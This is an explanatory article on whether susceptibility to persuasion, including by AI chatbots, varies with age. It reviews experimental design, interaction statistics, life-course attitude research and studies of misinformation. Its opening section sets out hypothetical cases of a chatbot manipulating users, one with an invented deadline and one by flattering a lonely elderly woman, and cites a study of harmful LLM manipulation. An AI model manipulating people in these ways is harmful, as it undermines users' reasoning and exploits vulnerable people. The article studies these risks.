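# Who is most susceptible to AI persuasion, and does vulnerability track age?

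## What susceptibility means and how an age pattern is measured

Susceptibility to persuasion is how much a person changes a belief, attitude or course of action in response to a given persuasive attempt. Psychologists were comparing it across ages in the early 1900s. The comparison has practical importance again because large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can argue a case with anyone who types to them.

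Two popular beliefs about age and susceptibility conflict. One is that susceptibility falls steadily from childhood through old age: children believe what adults tell them, teenagers are impressionable, and settled adults become harder to persuade with each decade. *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (Visser and Krosnick, 1998) documented this belief among American adults. If it were right, policy could protect the young most and reduce protection with age. The other belief is that older people are vulnerable, like the pensioner whom a stranger talks out of her savings. Evidence that could settle the matter is hard to gather, and much of the difficulty is arithmetic.

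### Persuasion, manipulation and vulnerability

Suppose a chatbot advises three users to put money into a risky fund. One is 16 and has £300 from a summer job. Another is 45 and has a salary and a pension. The third is 80 and lives on her savings.

Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action through communication, and it can be legitimate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. If the chatbot lays out the fund's charges and past losses, and the 45-year-old buys because she has examined the case and finds it sound, it has persuaded her rationally. If it invents a deadline ("this offer closes tonight") so that she buys before she has thought, it has manipulated her. The study counts that as a harm in itself because it undermines her ability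 to reason. A loss on the fund would be a separate harm.

Other sources define manipulation slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses the exploitation of weaknesses in how people make judgments. The invented deadline counts as manipulation on either account. A harder case is the 80-year-old who knows that the chatbot is flattering her but buys anyway because nobody else has talked to her this week. She is aware of the influence, but it still exploits her loneliness. Both cases count if manipulation is defined as influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness, so that they cannot properly weigh it.

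High susceptibility is therefore not always a defect. It is sensible to change your view a lot after hearing good evidence, and someone who never responds to any argument may be stubborn. This means that age differences in response to sound arguments may not match age differences in response to tricks.

Exposure is whether, and how often, a persuasive attempt reaches a person. Vulnerability is the overall risk of harm, which combines exposure and susceptibility with the size of the possible loss. A person can be high on one of these and low on another. The 16-year-old might talk to chatbots every day and follow their advice readily, yet have only £300 to lose. The 80-year-old might meet one bad recommendation in a year and lose money that she has no wages to replace. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses vulnerability in a similarly broad sense. Its *Guidance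 for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) describes a spectrum of risk that any customer may be on, and lists four characteristics that raise the risk: poor health, life events such as new caring duties, low resilience to shocks, and low capability, such as weak numeracy. Age is not on that list, though several of the items become more or less common with age.

Confusing exposure with susceptibility has been a problem in research on age for decades. Many older studies asked the same people the same question years apart and counted how many had changed their minds. As Visser and Krosnick point out, such stability depends on both how easily people change and how often anything challenges their views. A retired man whose opinions have not shifted in ten years may be resistant to opposing arguments, or he may not have heard any.

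### A persuasion experiment

Researchers can remove differences in exposure by delivering the persuasive attempt themselves. In the finance experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, which resembles the example above, participants believe they are testing an AI investment platform. They divide a hypothetical £1,000 (or its local equivalent) between a stable fund and a riskier one, and are then randomly assigned to groups. Some exchange at least five rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to favour one of the funds, while a control group reads static cards that lean towards one fund. Everyone then divides the money again and decides whether to stake a small real bonus on the chosen strategy, so the study records an action as well as an opinion.

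For each participant one can imagine two outcomes. Y(1) is the share of the money that she would put in the recommended fund after talking to the chatbot, and Y(0) is the share that she would put there without it. No one can observe both for the same person. But because chance alone sorts people into the two groups, the difference between the groups' averages is a fair estimate of the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for an average over people. The quantity that matters for an age pattern is the same average among people of a given age:

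E[Y(1) − Y(0) | age]

This is a conditional treatment effect, and age is a moderator if the size of the effect varies with it. Suppose that 25-year-olds put 78% in the recommended fund after using the chatbot and 70% without it, while 75-year-olds put in 58% and 50%. The younger group puts more in the fund in both conditions, but the chatbot adds 8 points at either age, so the two groups are equally susceptible on this measure. Data only from people who had used the chatbot would wrongly suggest that the younger group had followed its advice more.

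The size of a measured effect depends on what the control group received, so an effect measured against one-sided cards will usually be smaller than one measured against nothing. It also depends on where participants start, since a person who already has 95% of her money in the fund can move only 5 percentage points further. Finally, the chatbot gets the same instructions for participants of every age but adapts its conversation to each one, so an age difference may reflect what the chatbot wrote as well as how participants responded to it.

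Randomisation also has a limit, because the experimenter can assign the chatbot but not age. The effect among 75-year-olds is a sound estimate of how that group responds, which may be all that someone deciding whom to protect needs. It does not show that being 75 causes the response, because 75-year-olds also differ from 25-year-olds in schooling, health, wealth and familiarity with computers. Statisticians disagree about how to estimate relationships of this kind, partly over which question the estimate is meant to answer. *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* (2025) argues that critics of one popular method never clearly define the causal quantity they want to estimate.

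### Shapes, and how a study misses a bend

Susceptibility could decline steadily with age, stay flat or rise. It could also be non-monotone, meaning that it changes direction, if it is high in youth, low in midlife and high again in old age. There are theories of attitude change over life for most of these patterns, and for a variant in which susceptibility drops sharply after early adulthood and then stays low.

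Most studies are poorly suited to distinguishing the shapes, because researchers usually test for an age pattern by fitting a straight line to the effects or by splitting the sample into young and old. The table applies both methods to invented effects, in percentage points, for equal numbers of people aged 25, 50 and 75.

| Shape | True effect at 25, 50, 75 | Best straight line at 25, 50, 75 | Effect at 75 minus effect at 25 |
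|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 8, 6, 4 | 8, 6, 4 | −4 |
| Flat | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
| Rising | 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8 | +4 |
| High at both ends | 8, 4, 8 | 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 0 |
| High at both ends, higher in youth | 8, 4, 6 | 7, 6, 5 | −2 |

With effects of 8, 4 and 8, neither method detects an age pattern, and researchers would report that age does not matter, although the chatbot moves the young and the old twice as far as the middle-aged. Effects of 8, 4 and 6 are more misleading. Given enough participants, both methods detect a decline, which seems to support the usual assumption. But the fitted line puts 50-year-olds at 6 points and 75-year-olds at 5, when the true values are 4 and 6. Anyone who used that line to decide whom to protect would rank the two older groups in the wrong order.

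The usual remedy, which Visser and Krosnick adopted, is to add the square of age to the regression so that the fitted line can curve. This can detect a real bend, but Simonsohn (2017) showed in *Two-lines* that under realistic conditions it can also find a U shape every time in data that contain none, for instance where the true relationship only levels off. Simonsohn (2025) explains in *Bending Over Backwards* that a quadratic curve cannot fall steeply and then stay flat, because it must eventually turn back up. If a sample is concentrated at young ages, and the effect drops quickly there before levelling off, the fitted curve may rise at age 70 even though the data from 70-year-olds show no rise.

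Simonsohn instead proposes estimating two lines, one below a breakpoint and one above it, and accepting a U shape only if the slopes have opposite signs and each is statistically significant. In a persuasion experiment, researchers would have to show both that the chatbot's effect falls with age up to some point and that it rises afterwards, and few samples are large enough for that.

### Why moderators need so many people

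An average effect compares two groups. An age difference in the effect compares two such comparisons, and the errors of all four groups add up. Take N people, half under 50 and half over, with half of each age group using the chatbot. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome within a group, that is, how much individuals ordinarily vary. The standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically strays by chance, are:

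Average effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Difference in effect between the age groups: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the age difference is twice that of the average effect. If the age difference is also half the size of the average effect, it is four times harder to distinguish from noise. Precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, so a study needs 4² = 16 times as many people. The statistician Andrew Gelman popularized this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). "Interaction" is the technical term for an effect that varies between groups.

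Suppose σ is 25 points and the chatbot's effect is 10 points among the young and 6 among the old, so the average effect is 8 and the difference is 4. A study needs about 306 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and 4,900 for the same chance of detecting the age difference.

The factor of 16 assumes that the difference between the groups is half the average effect. Gelman works through alternatives in a follow-up of the same title (2023). If the effects are 12 and 4 points, their difference equals their average, and the factor drops to 4. If the chatbot moves the young by 16 points and the old not at all, a sample large enough to detect the average effect is also large enough to detect the age difference. Some commenters on Gelman's posts objected that there is no general reason to expect a half-sized difference, and Gelman agreed that it is a starting point and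 that the right assumption depends on the application. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types, each with its own recommended sample size. For age, planning for a modest difference still seems sensible, since it would be odd if a chatbot that persuades one half of the population had no effect on the other.

Detecting a bend in the age pattern takes more people than detecting a simple difference. Suppose a sample is divided into equal thirds aged around 25, 50 and 75, with effects of 8, 4 and 8 points. By the same arithmetic, an 80% chance of detecting the fall from youth to midlife takes 7,350 people. The later rise takes the same number, but the chance of detecting both in one study is below 80%. If the effect at 75 is 6 points, the rise is only 2 points, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes 29,400 people.

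Small studies tend to miss real age differences and exaggerate the ones they find. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference between groups half that size. Such a study will therefore usually find no significant age difference even when one exists, so this result is weak evidence that susceptibility is the same at all ages. When the study does find a significant difference, its estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

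### Birth years and missing people

Even a large sample compares people who differ in more than age. A 16-year-old in 2026 was born in 2010 and an 80-year-old in 1946. A difference caused by when people were born, rather than how old they are, is a cohort effect. Schooling is the standard example. Visser and Krosnick cite census figures showing that 18% of Americans aged 18 to 24 had completed a year or more of college in 1952, compared with 45% in 1993. If education makes people harder to persuade, later generations will look more resistant than their youth alone would make them, which can hide a real decline in susceptibility with age. Adjusting for education helps with that difference, but researchers can't adjust for everything that separates the generations, which may prove to include growing up with chatbots. Repeating an experiment over many years would help to separate age effects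 from cohort effects, but chatbots are too new for that and change too quickly.

Recruitment adds a further distortion, because most chatbot experiments find their participants through online panels, whose older members are unusual. *Recruiting older adult participants through crowdsourcing platforms* (2022) describes older adults on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two of the main platforms, as generally healthy, technologically active and well educated. Munger, Gopal and colleagues (2021), in *Accessibility and generalizability*, advise against using Mechanical Turk when an effect may vary with age or digital literacy, because the people missing from it may be the ones who respond differently.

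Suppose the true effects are again 8, 4 and 8 points, and that the 8 points at age 75 are an average of 4 among people who are at ease with computers and 12 among an equal number who are not. A panel that included only the 75-year-olds at ease with computers would show effects of 8, 4 and 4. It would miss the upturn in old age, and recruiting more people in the same way would not correct the error.

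Many samples also cover the youngest and oldest people poorly. Adult panels start at 18, so they exclude the 16-year-old and can't test the part of the assumption about growing up. At the other end, some samples stop near 70, and others put everyone over 65 into a single band. Visser and Krosnick note that a band from 65 to 90 contains many more people near 65 than near 90. If four-fifths of the band are under 75 and respond by 4 points, while the rest respond by 8, the average is 4.8, and the 80-year-old with the risky fund appears barely more persuadable than the 45-year-old.

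## How openness to attitude change varies over adult life

Nearly all the pre-chatbot evidence on age and attitude change concerns Americans' opinions on politics and social issues. In most of it, people in their late teens and early twenties change their minds more readily than people of 45, but findings conflict on what happens after 65.

### Four hypotheses

The increasing persistence hypothesis, which the sociologist Norval Glenn developed in the 1970s, matches the popular belief that people become more set in their views with age. It predicts that susceptibility to attitude change falls gradually from early adulthood to the end of life. As people accumulate experiences that bear on an opinion, each new one counts for less. People also settle among friends and colleagues with similar lives and views, who reinforce what they already think.

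The impressionable years hypothesis, which the psychologist David Sears described in 1975, predicts that openness to attitude change falls sharply after early adulthood and then stays low. Young adults vote, work full time and deal with public institutions for the first time, so they have to form opinions on many subjects within a few years. The hypothesis holds that these opinions change little once formed.

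Sears later discussed a third possibility, the life stages hypothesis, in which openness to attitude change rises again in old age. Retirement and widowhood give people new roles, as leaving home once did. Friends who shared their opinions die or lose touch, and the mental skills that people use to argue against a message weaken.

The fourth hypothesis is lifelong openness, a name researchers use for two different claims. Henry and Sears (2009), in *The Crystallization of Contemporary Racial Prejudice across the Lifespan*, take it to mean that people are equally open to attitude change at all ages, which gives a flat line. Visser and Krosnick call the flat line "perpetual susceptibility" and keep "lifelong openness" for the weaker claim that adults of every age remain open to some degree, which is compatible with any of the curves.

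Which hypothesis is right matters most for someone like the 80-year-old with the risky fund. She is harder to persuade than the 45-year-old under the increasing persistence hypothesis, about as hard to persuade under the impressionable years hypothesis, and easier to persuade under the life stages hypothesis.

### Real change and unreliable answers

Measurement error, like differences in exposure, can distort studies that interview the same people years apart. Someone's answers may differ because they changed their mind, or because they misheard a question or chose between "agree" and "strongly agree" more or less at random. If these errors are more common at some ages than at others, they produce a false age pattern.

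A third interview allows researchers to separate the two, because real change accumulates over time and random error does not. Let ρ be the reliability of the answers, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences of opinion. Let s be the correlation between people's true opinions at one interview and at the next. In the simplest model both stay constant, and the correlations between the recorded answers are:

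First and second interviews, or second and third: ρ × s

First and third interviews: ρ × s²

Dividing the second expression by the first gives s. Suppose neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.63 both for people under 25 and for people over 65, so that two interviews alone would make the groups look equally changeable. If the first and third interviews correlate at 0.44 for the young and 0.57 for the old, then s is 0.44/0.63, or about 0.7, for the young and 0.57/0.63, or about 0.9, for the old. In this example, the young really changed their minds, while the old mostly kept theirs but answered less reliably (ρ is 0.7 for the old and 0.9 for the young).

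Krosnick and Alwin's *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989) applied more elaborate models of this kind to interviews from American election studies of 1956–1960, 1972–1976 and 1980. The results favoured the impressionable years hypothesis and contradicted a gradual decline. The oldest respondents' answers matched less well from one interview to the next, but they were also less reliable, and once the models allowed for that, there was no sign of the upturn in openness to change that the life stages hypothesis predicts in old age. Visser and Krosnick suggest that less reliable answers may also explain Sears's earlier finding that racial attitudes were least stable among the very young and the very old.

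Such models correct for unreliable answers but not for differences in exposure to experiences that might change attitudes. Tyler and Schuller (1991) tried to account for exposure by asking people about their good and bad dealings with government and comparing these with their later attitudes. Attitudes were more stable at older ages, as the increasing persistence hypothesis predicts. However, younger people had more of some of these experiences, and the link between the quality of an experience and later attitudes was strongest among older people. Tyler and Schuller concluded that older adults were at least as responsive to such experiences as younger ones.

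Visser and Krosnick object that people's attitudes may affect the experiences they report, rather than the other way around. A man who expects officials to be rude may provoke rudeness, notice it more, or remember the encounter as worse than it was. If older people do this more than younger people, the strong link between their attitudes and reported experiences is little evidence of their openness to change.

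### Challenging opinions directly

Visser and Krosnick therefore challenged people's opinions directly, in telephone interviews with representative samples. This removed most of the difference in exposure to such challenges and reached people who would never have come to a laboratory.

In the first study, 1,511 American adults heard about an invented war between two countries and said whether the United States should send troops. The interviewer then asked whether they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and 46% said yes. In the second study, 1,113 adults in the San Francisco Bay area gave their views on four policies on race. After each answer, the interviewer gave a reason against it. For instance, supporters of preferential college admission for black students heard that it might mean fewer places for qualified white students. In all, 73% said they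 would change their minds on at least one policy.

People may say they have changed their minds just to be agreeable, and young adults may be especially keen to make a good impression. In the second study, Visser and Krosnick therefore asked respondents how much they cared about being accepted by others. Those who cared more changed more, but the age pattern remained after controlling for this.

In the third study, the interviewer didn't pressure anyone, and nobody argued for either side. Visser and Krosnick randomly divided 505 adults in Ohio into two groups. One group said whether global warming would be good or bad before answering a series of questions about its likely effects, and the other said so afterwards. Thinking through the effects beforehand raised the proportion who called global warming bad by 16 percentage points.

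In all three studies, the curve that best fitted the responses showed high openness to attitude change at both ends of adult life, with a low point at about 60 in the first study and about 50 in the other two. In the first study, the bend in the curve was not significant at the usual threshold, even on a lenient one-sided test. With all three studies combined, it was statistically clear but small.

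The fall after youth is easy to see in the raw figures, but the rise in old age is not. When Visser and Krosnick sorted the first sample into age bands, the proportions who changed their minds, adjusted for education, sex and race, were:

| Age | Would change their minds |
|---|---|
| 18–25 | 57% |
| 26–35 | 49% |
| 36–50 | 44% |
| 51–65 | 45% |
| 66 and over | 43% |

The other two samples gave similar results. The results across these age bands seem to fit the impressionable-years hypothesis much better than the life-stages hypothesis. Visser and Krosnick reply that the oldest band contains too few very old people to show the late-life rise. This is possible given their own estimates. The fitted curve in the first study falls by about 14 points between ages 18 and 60, regains only about 1 point by 75, and at 89 is still less than 6 points above its lowest value.

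But if the rise comes so late, the evidence for it depends on a few very old respondents and on a type of curve that has to turn upwards somewhere. In the second study, the curve even puts the oldest respondents above the youngest, although a straight line through the same answers slopes downwards. Visser and Krosnick relied on a single curve, but a separate line for people past the low point, as Simonsohn recommends, would have tested the rise directly.

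### Why attitudes might be strongest in midlife

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it resists change, lasts, and affects how a person thinks and acts. Attitudes tend to be stronger when people consider an issue important, feel certain about it and know a lot about it. Visser and Krosnick looked at how these three characteristics vary with age in national surveys from 1984 and 1996, each with about 1,500 to 2,300 respondents.

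The importance people attached to political issues, their perceived knowledge and their certainty were all highest in the middle of adult life. Importance rose until age 45 or 50 and began to drop after about 65. Perceived knowledge, meaning how much of the necessary information people thought they had, peaked at about 55. Certainty rose less in early adulthood and started falling sooner, and the oldest respondents were less certain than the youngest.

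Visser and Krosnick suggest that each of these changes leads to the next. A woman who starts paying taxes and raising children finds that public issues affect her, so she reads about them and becomes confident in her opinions. After she retires, some of those issues matter less to her, and her knowledge of them fades.

The surveys that measured importance, certainty and knowledge did not try to persuade anyone, so the evidence for this chain is that two sets of curves have similar shapes. Sex differences fit the chain less well, because women rated the issues as more important than men did but changed their minds slightly more often in the persuasion studies. The Bay area study also did not support isolation as a cause of attitude change, since the number of adults in a household had no relationship with it. Isolation was a plausible cause because the proportion of people living alone rose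 from about 30% in midlife to about 50% among those aged 75 or older, and people who live alone might have nobody to back up their opinions.

Eaton, Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course*, proposed a different cause: middle-aged people hold more positions of power than younger or older people, and others expect the powerful to be firm. In a survey of 912 American workers, authority over other employees peaked at around 50. In census data on 809,627 adults, the proportion who were managers also peaked in midlife. A survey of 553 people found that the middle-aged were the most likely to say it is better to have definite opinions than to stay neutral.

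To test whether power could cause that preference, Eaton and colleagues gave 49 students a vocabulary exercise. Among students whose exercise included words such as "boss" and "dominate", 62.5% preferred definite opinions, compared with 24% of the others. This evidence is weak because the groups were small and many experiments that try to influence people by showing them related words have failed to replicate.

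The main test used a national sample of 1,738 adults. The 1,449 who supported the death penalty or were neutral about it read a message against it, then rated their support again. With ratings rescaled to 0–100, the fitted curve for attitude change falls by about 4 points between ages 18 and 50, then rises by about 8 points by age 93.

When Eaton and colleagues analysed men and women separately, the curve appeared only among men, and women's responses were unrelated to age. The difference between the sexes fell just short of statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. Among the men, those who spent most of their working time supervising others changed their attitudes less, and this accounted for part of the age pattern. Women's power at work also peaked in midlife, but it did not predict how much their attitudes changed. Eaton and colleagues suggest that many middle-aged women also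 have caring roles, in which others expect them to be accommodating.

This test had no control group, and some people answer a question differently the second time, whatever they have read in between. Eaton and colleagues also selected people whose first answer was neutral or favourable. Anyone who gave such an answer by mistake would tend to move towards opposition the second time and appear to have responded to the message. If the oldest people answer least reliably, as Krosnick and Alwin found, they would seem the most persuadable even if they were not. The first two telephone studies by Visser and Krosnick also lacked a control group. Their global warming study avoids this problem because chance decided who answered before and who answered after, and it also found the bend. But it had only 505 participants, which is few for comparing age groups.

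The strength of an attitude also depends on its subject. Visser and Krosnick note that government pensions may become more important to people as they age, while other political issues become less important. An 80-year-old may have strong opinions about managing her savings but weak ones about a new kind of fund. A 45-year-old who has never invested may have no opinion on either. Findings about attitudes to foreign policy or the death penalty do not show which of them a chatbot could more easily persuade to buy the fund.

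### Later evidence from other surveys

Eaton and colleagues cite two further persuasion studies, from 2004 and 2008, in which older adults were easier to persuade than middle-aged adults. Visser co-authored both, as well as the studies above, so these findings do not come from independent teams.

Henry and Sears studied symbolic racism, a set of beliefs that includes the idea that black Americans would be as well off as whites if they only tried harder. They used two sets of American election surveys, with 1,224 white adults in the early 1990s and 861 in 2000. One of their measures was how consistently people responded to four related statements, since someone with a settled view should give matching answers however each statement is worded. Consistency was highest at age 39 in both sets of surveys, stayed fairly level into the fifties and then declined. The decline also appeared when Henry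 and Sears replaced a U-shaped formula with a smoothing method that follows the data more closely.

Henry and Sears could partly check for a cohort effect by comparing two periods. If the decline belonged to one generation, it should have started at a later age in 2000 than in the early 1990s. The peak in consistency did not move. On another measure, how closely racial beliefs matched views on the death penalty, the peak moved from age 40 to 48, but the margins of error were wide enough to allow for no movement. In the one sample they could follow for two years, attitudes were most stable at about 40. They did not separate real change from unreliable answers, so the results could mean that older people's opinions become easier to change, or only that their answers become noisier.

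Other evidence does not show a late-life decline in stability. In the studies that Henry and Sears review, Converse (1976) and Miller and Shanks (1996) found that Americans' attachment to a political party kept strengthening throughout life, as the increasing persistence hypothesis predicts. Jennings and Markus (1984) studied how stable people's party loyalties were and found the impressionable years pattern, in which stability rises in early adulthood and changes little afterwards. Even for a single well-studied attitude, the age pattern depends on whether researchers measure how strongly people hold it or how rarely they change it.

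Older people's opinions can change substantially. *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler, 2007) tracked American birth cohorts as they aged. The data covered 46,510 people surveyed between 1972 and 2004, according to Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*. On some subjects, such as race and the civil liberties of communists, older cohorts moved further in a liberal direction than younger ones. The surveys questioned different people each time, and older people may have had further to move. The result still counts against the idea that opinions become fixed in old age, but it cannot show how much a given argument would change them.

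### Reception and yielding

The four hypotheses treat susceptibility as a single quantity. In the 1960s, the social psychologist William McGuire argued that it has two components, which can move in opposite directions. A person must first take a message in, by paying attention to it and understanding it. McGuire called this reception. She must then accept what it says, which he called yielding. The probability that a message influences her is:

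P(influence) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

Yielding here means the chance that someone who has taken in the message accepts it. McGuire applied the model to personal characteristics such as intelligence. A very intelligent listener follows more of a difficult argument but also spots more of its flaws, so people of moderate intelligence may be the easiest to persuade.

The same reasoning applies to age. The values in this table are invented. The last column repeats the calculation for a message so simple that 95% of people at every age take it in.

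| Life stage | Reception | Yielding | Influence | Influence of a very simple message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Adolescence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Midlife | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Late life | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Between childhood and midlife, people steadily get better at taking in a message (reception) and less willing to accept it (yielding). Influence rises and then falls over this period because children miss most of the message and middle-aged people reject most of it.

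After midlife both trends reverse. Older people take in less of the message, which protects them, but they accept more of what they do take in. With these numbers the second change is larger, so influence rises to 0.42. If yielding in late life were 0.45, however, influence would be about the same as in midlife, and if it were 0.40, influence would be lower. The model can therefore reproduce the life stages, impressionable years or increasing persistence curve, depending on the values chosen. It makes a testable prediction only when someone measures reception and yielding separately.

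Multiplying the averages for an age group can also mislead. Suppose that half of the people in late life have reception of 0.9 and yielding of 0.3, and the other half have 0.5 and 0.9. The averages are 0.7 and 0.6, as in the table, but the average influence is (0.27 + 0.45)/2 = 0.36, not 0.42. The product of the averages is too high because the people who understand the message best are also the most likely to reject it.

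Visser and Krosnick cite reviews which found that performance on mental tasks declines from about age 20, and more steeply after 50. Someone who processes information more slowly may lose track of a long argument, which reduces reception, but may also be slower to think of an objection, which increases yielding. A lower score on a test of mental speed therefore does not by itself indicate whether a person is easier to persuade.

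Falling mental speed can't explain why people become harder to persuade in the first half of adult life. Mental speed begins to decline at about the age when this change starts, so something else must more than offset the effect of slower thinking. Knowledge is a likely candidate. In the 1960s the psychologists John Horn and Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ones, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Crystallized abilities hold up much longer. An older person may therefore follow and criticise an argument about a familiar subject as well as she ever did, but struggle with one about a financial product that did not exist when she was working.

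Cases where the message is easy provide evidence that reception matters. In the three persuasion studies by Visser and Krosnick, less educated people changed their minds slightly more than better educated people. The challenges were short and everyone heard them, so differences in yielding would have mattered most. Early studies of children are consistent with the last column of the table, in which children are the most persuadable group. One from 1907–08 found three times as much change at ages 7 to 14 as at 16 to 19, and one from 1958 found almost three times as much at 8 as at 14. None of these early studies used representative samples.

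A chatbot may bring more of its messages closer to that last column, because it can explain a point again in simpler words when a user does not follow it, which a fixed text such as a newspaper article cannot do. If that raises reception among people who would otherwise have missed the message, the age pattern for chatbots will depend mainly on yielding, and age differences measured with fixed texts may be a poor guide to that pattern.

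## Judging true and false claims at different ages

Accepting a persuasive message often requires believing a factual claim, for instance that a fund has never lost money. Most research on how adults of different ages handle false claims concerns online news, much of it about American politics. Older adults look the most susceptible in records of what people read and share online, but when asked whether a headline is true, they usually do at least as well as younger adults.

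### False news during American elections

Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019), in *Less than you think*, surveyed American adults during the 2016 presidential campaign and asked for access to the links on their Facebook timelines. They checked the links of 1,191 people against a list of fake-news websites. People over 65 had shared an average of 0.75 articles from these sites, compared with 0.26 in the next-oldest group. With ideology, education and the total number of links held constant, people over 65 shared nearly seven times as many of these articles as people under 30.

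In the same model, people aged 30 to 44 shared about twice as many articles as the youngest group, and people aged 45 to 65 about three times as many, though neither difference was statistically significant. The estimates rise with each age band, with no sign of a second peak in youth. With a different list of sites, the oldest group shared three to four times as many articles as the youngest.

The sevenfold difference is between small numbers, and most older users had shared no hoaxes. Of the people in the study, 91.5% had shared nothing from the listed sites, while four people had shared between 11 and 50 articles each. According to a summary by NewsLab, 11% of users aged 65 and over had shared a hoax, compared with 3% of those aged 18 to 29.

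Sharing was even more concentrated on Twitter. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) linked 16,442 accounts to American voter records and estimated what each person could have seen from posts by the accounts they followed. 1% of users had 80% of the exposures to fake-news sites, and 0.1%, or about 16 people, made 79.8% of the shares.

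Grinberg and colleagues excluded these extreme users. Among the rest, links to fake-news sites made up 1.18% of the political links in the average person's feed, and the proportion rose with age in every political group. Age also predicted whether someone shared such links, but only weakly in a model that accounted for exposure. This is consistent with older users sharing more fake news largely because they saw more of it.

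The heaviest sharers were older than average in the next election too. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered voters in 2020 and found that 2,107 of them shared 80% of the group's fake news. Their average age was 58, 17 years above the average for all the voters. Three-quarters of their posts were reposts. Their sharing may greatly affect what other people see, but it is little evidence of how an ordinary 80-year-old would respond to a false claim.

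### Discrimination ability and response bias

Researchers usually measure what people believe by showing them a mix of true and false headlines and asking which are true. Someone can do well on the false headlines because they are good at telling true claims from false ones, which is called discrimination ability, or because they tend to call claims false whether or not they are. That tendency, or the opposite tendency to call claims true, is called response bias.

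Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, separates the two. Let H be the hit rate, the proportion of true headlines that a person calls true, and FA the false-alarm rate, the proportion of false headlines that she calls true. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, give the standard formulas:

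Discrimination ability: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(FA)]/2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing. A positive c means she leans towards "false", and a negative c means she leans towards "true". The table applies the formulas to four invented readers, who each judge equal numbers of true and false headlines.

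| Reader | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 85% | 50% | 67.5% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Sceptical | 50% | 15% | 67.5% | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Discerning | 70% | 15% | 77.5% | 1.56 | 0.26 |

The sceptical reader believes far fewer false headlines than the trusting reader, but she is no better at telling true from false because she also rejects half of the true ones. The discerning reader believes as few false headlines as the sceptical reader but accepts 70% of the true ones.

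A study that uses only false claims cannot show whether people who reject them can tell true from false or are just sceptical of everything. In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, Craig and Vijaykumar (2023) asked British adults to rate ten myths about COVID-19, such as the claim that garlic cures it. The 231 participants aged 18 to 35 rated the myths as more truthful than the 237 participants aged 55 and over did, and were more willing to share them. The older participants may have known more about the disease or been more sceptical of claims in general.

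In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) separated discrimination ability from response bias, using pooled raw data from 31 American experiments with 11,561 participants aged 18 to 88 and 256,337 judgments of headlines. Participants were right 68% of the time. Older participants had greater discrimination ability (the estimated effect of age was 0.38, with a 95% credible interval from 0.29 to 0.47). They also leaned more towards "false", with an estimated effect on response bias of −0.19 (negative values here mean a lean towards "false", unlike in the formula for c). They resembled the discerning reader in the table.

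The analysis estimated a single slope for age, so it could have missed a late-life decline in the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The experiments probably also included few people over 75, since the average participant was 41, with a standard deviation of about 16 years.

*Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news* (Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler, 2024) suggests that older adults are more sceptical of headlines. It used three surveys from 2018, with 9,944 respondents selected to resemble the American population. On a four-point accuracy scale, people aged 60 and over rated both false and mainstream headlines about 0.16 points lower than people under 30 did. The gap between ratings of mainstream and false headlines, which measures discernment, was almost the same in both age groups.

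The choice of control variables may explain part of this disagreement. Lyons and colleagues adjusted for political knowledge and interest, both of which rose with age in their data. If people learn about politics as they get older, and this helps them spot false headlines, the adjustment removes some of the advantage of age. The unadjusted comparison is more useful for deciding whom to protect. Neither analysis suggests that older adults are worse at recognising plainly false headlines.

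### Why sharing and judging differ

Researchers have not agreed on why the sharing records and the headline tests conflict. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, lists several possible causes, including poor digital skills, greater trust in news and motives for sharing that have little to do with accuracy.

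Differences in recruitment could explain part of the conflict. Sultan and colleagues warn that their older participants may have been unusually good with computers. They also found that participants from Mechanical Turk discriminated better than those from Lucid, another recruitment platform, so the source of a sample affects the results. But differences between samples cannot explain the whole conflict, because Lyons and colleagues found it within a single sample. Among respondents who let them record website visits, those aged 60 and over made about 0.5 more visits to dubious news sites than those under 30, although their age group was no worse at judging headlines. All the respondents came from an internet panel, so this comparison leaves out people who are rarely online.

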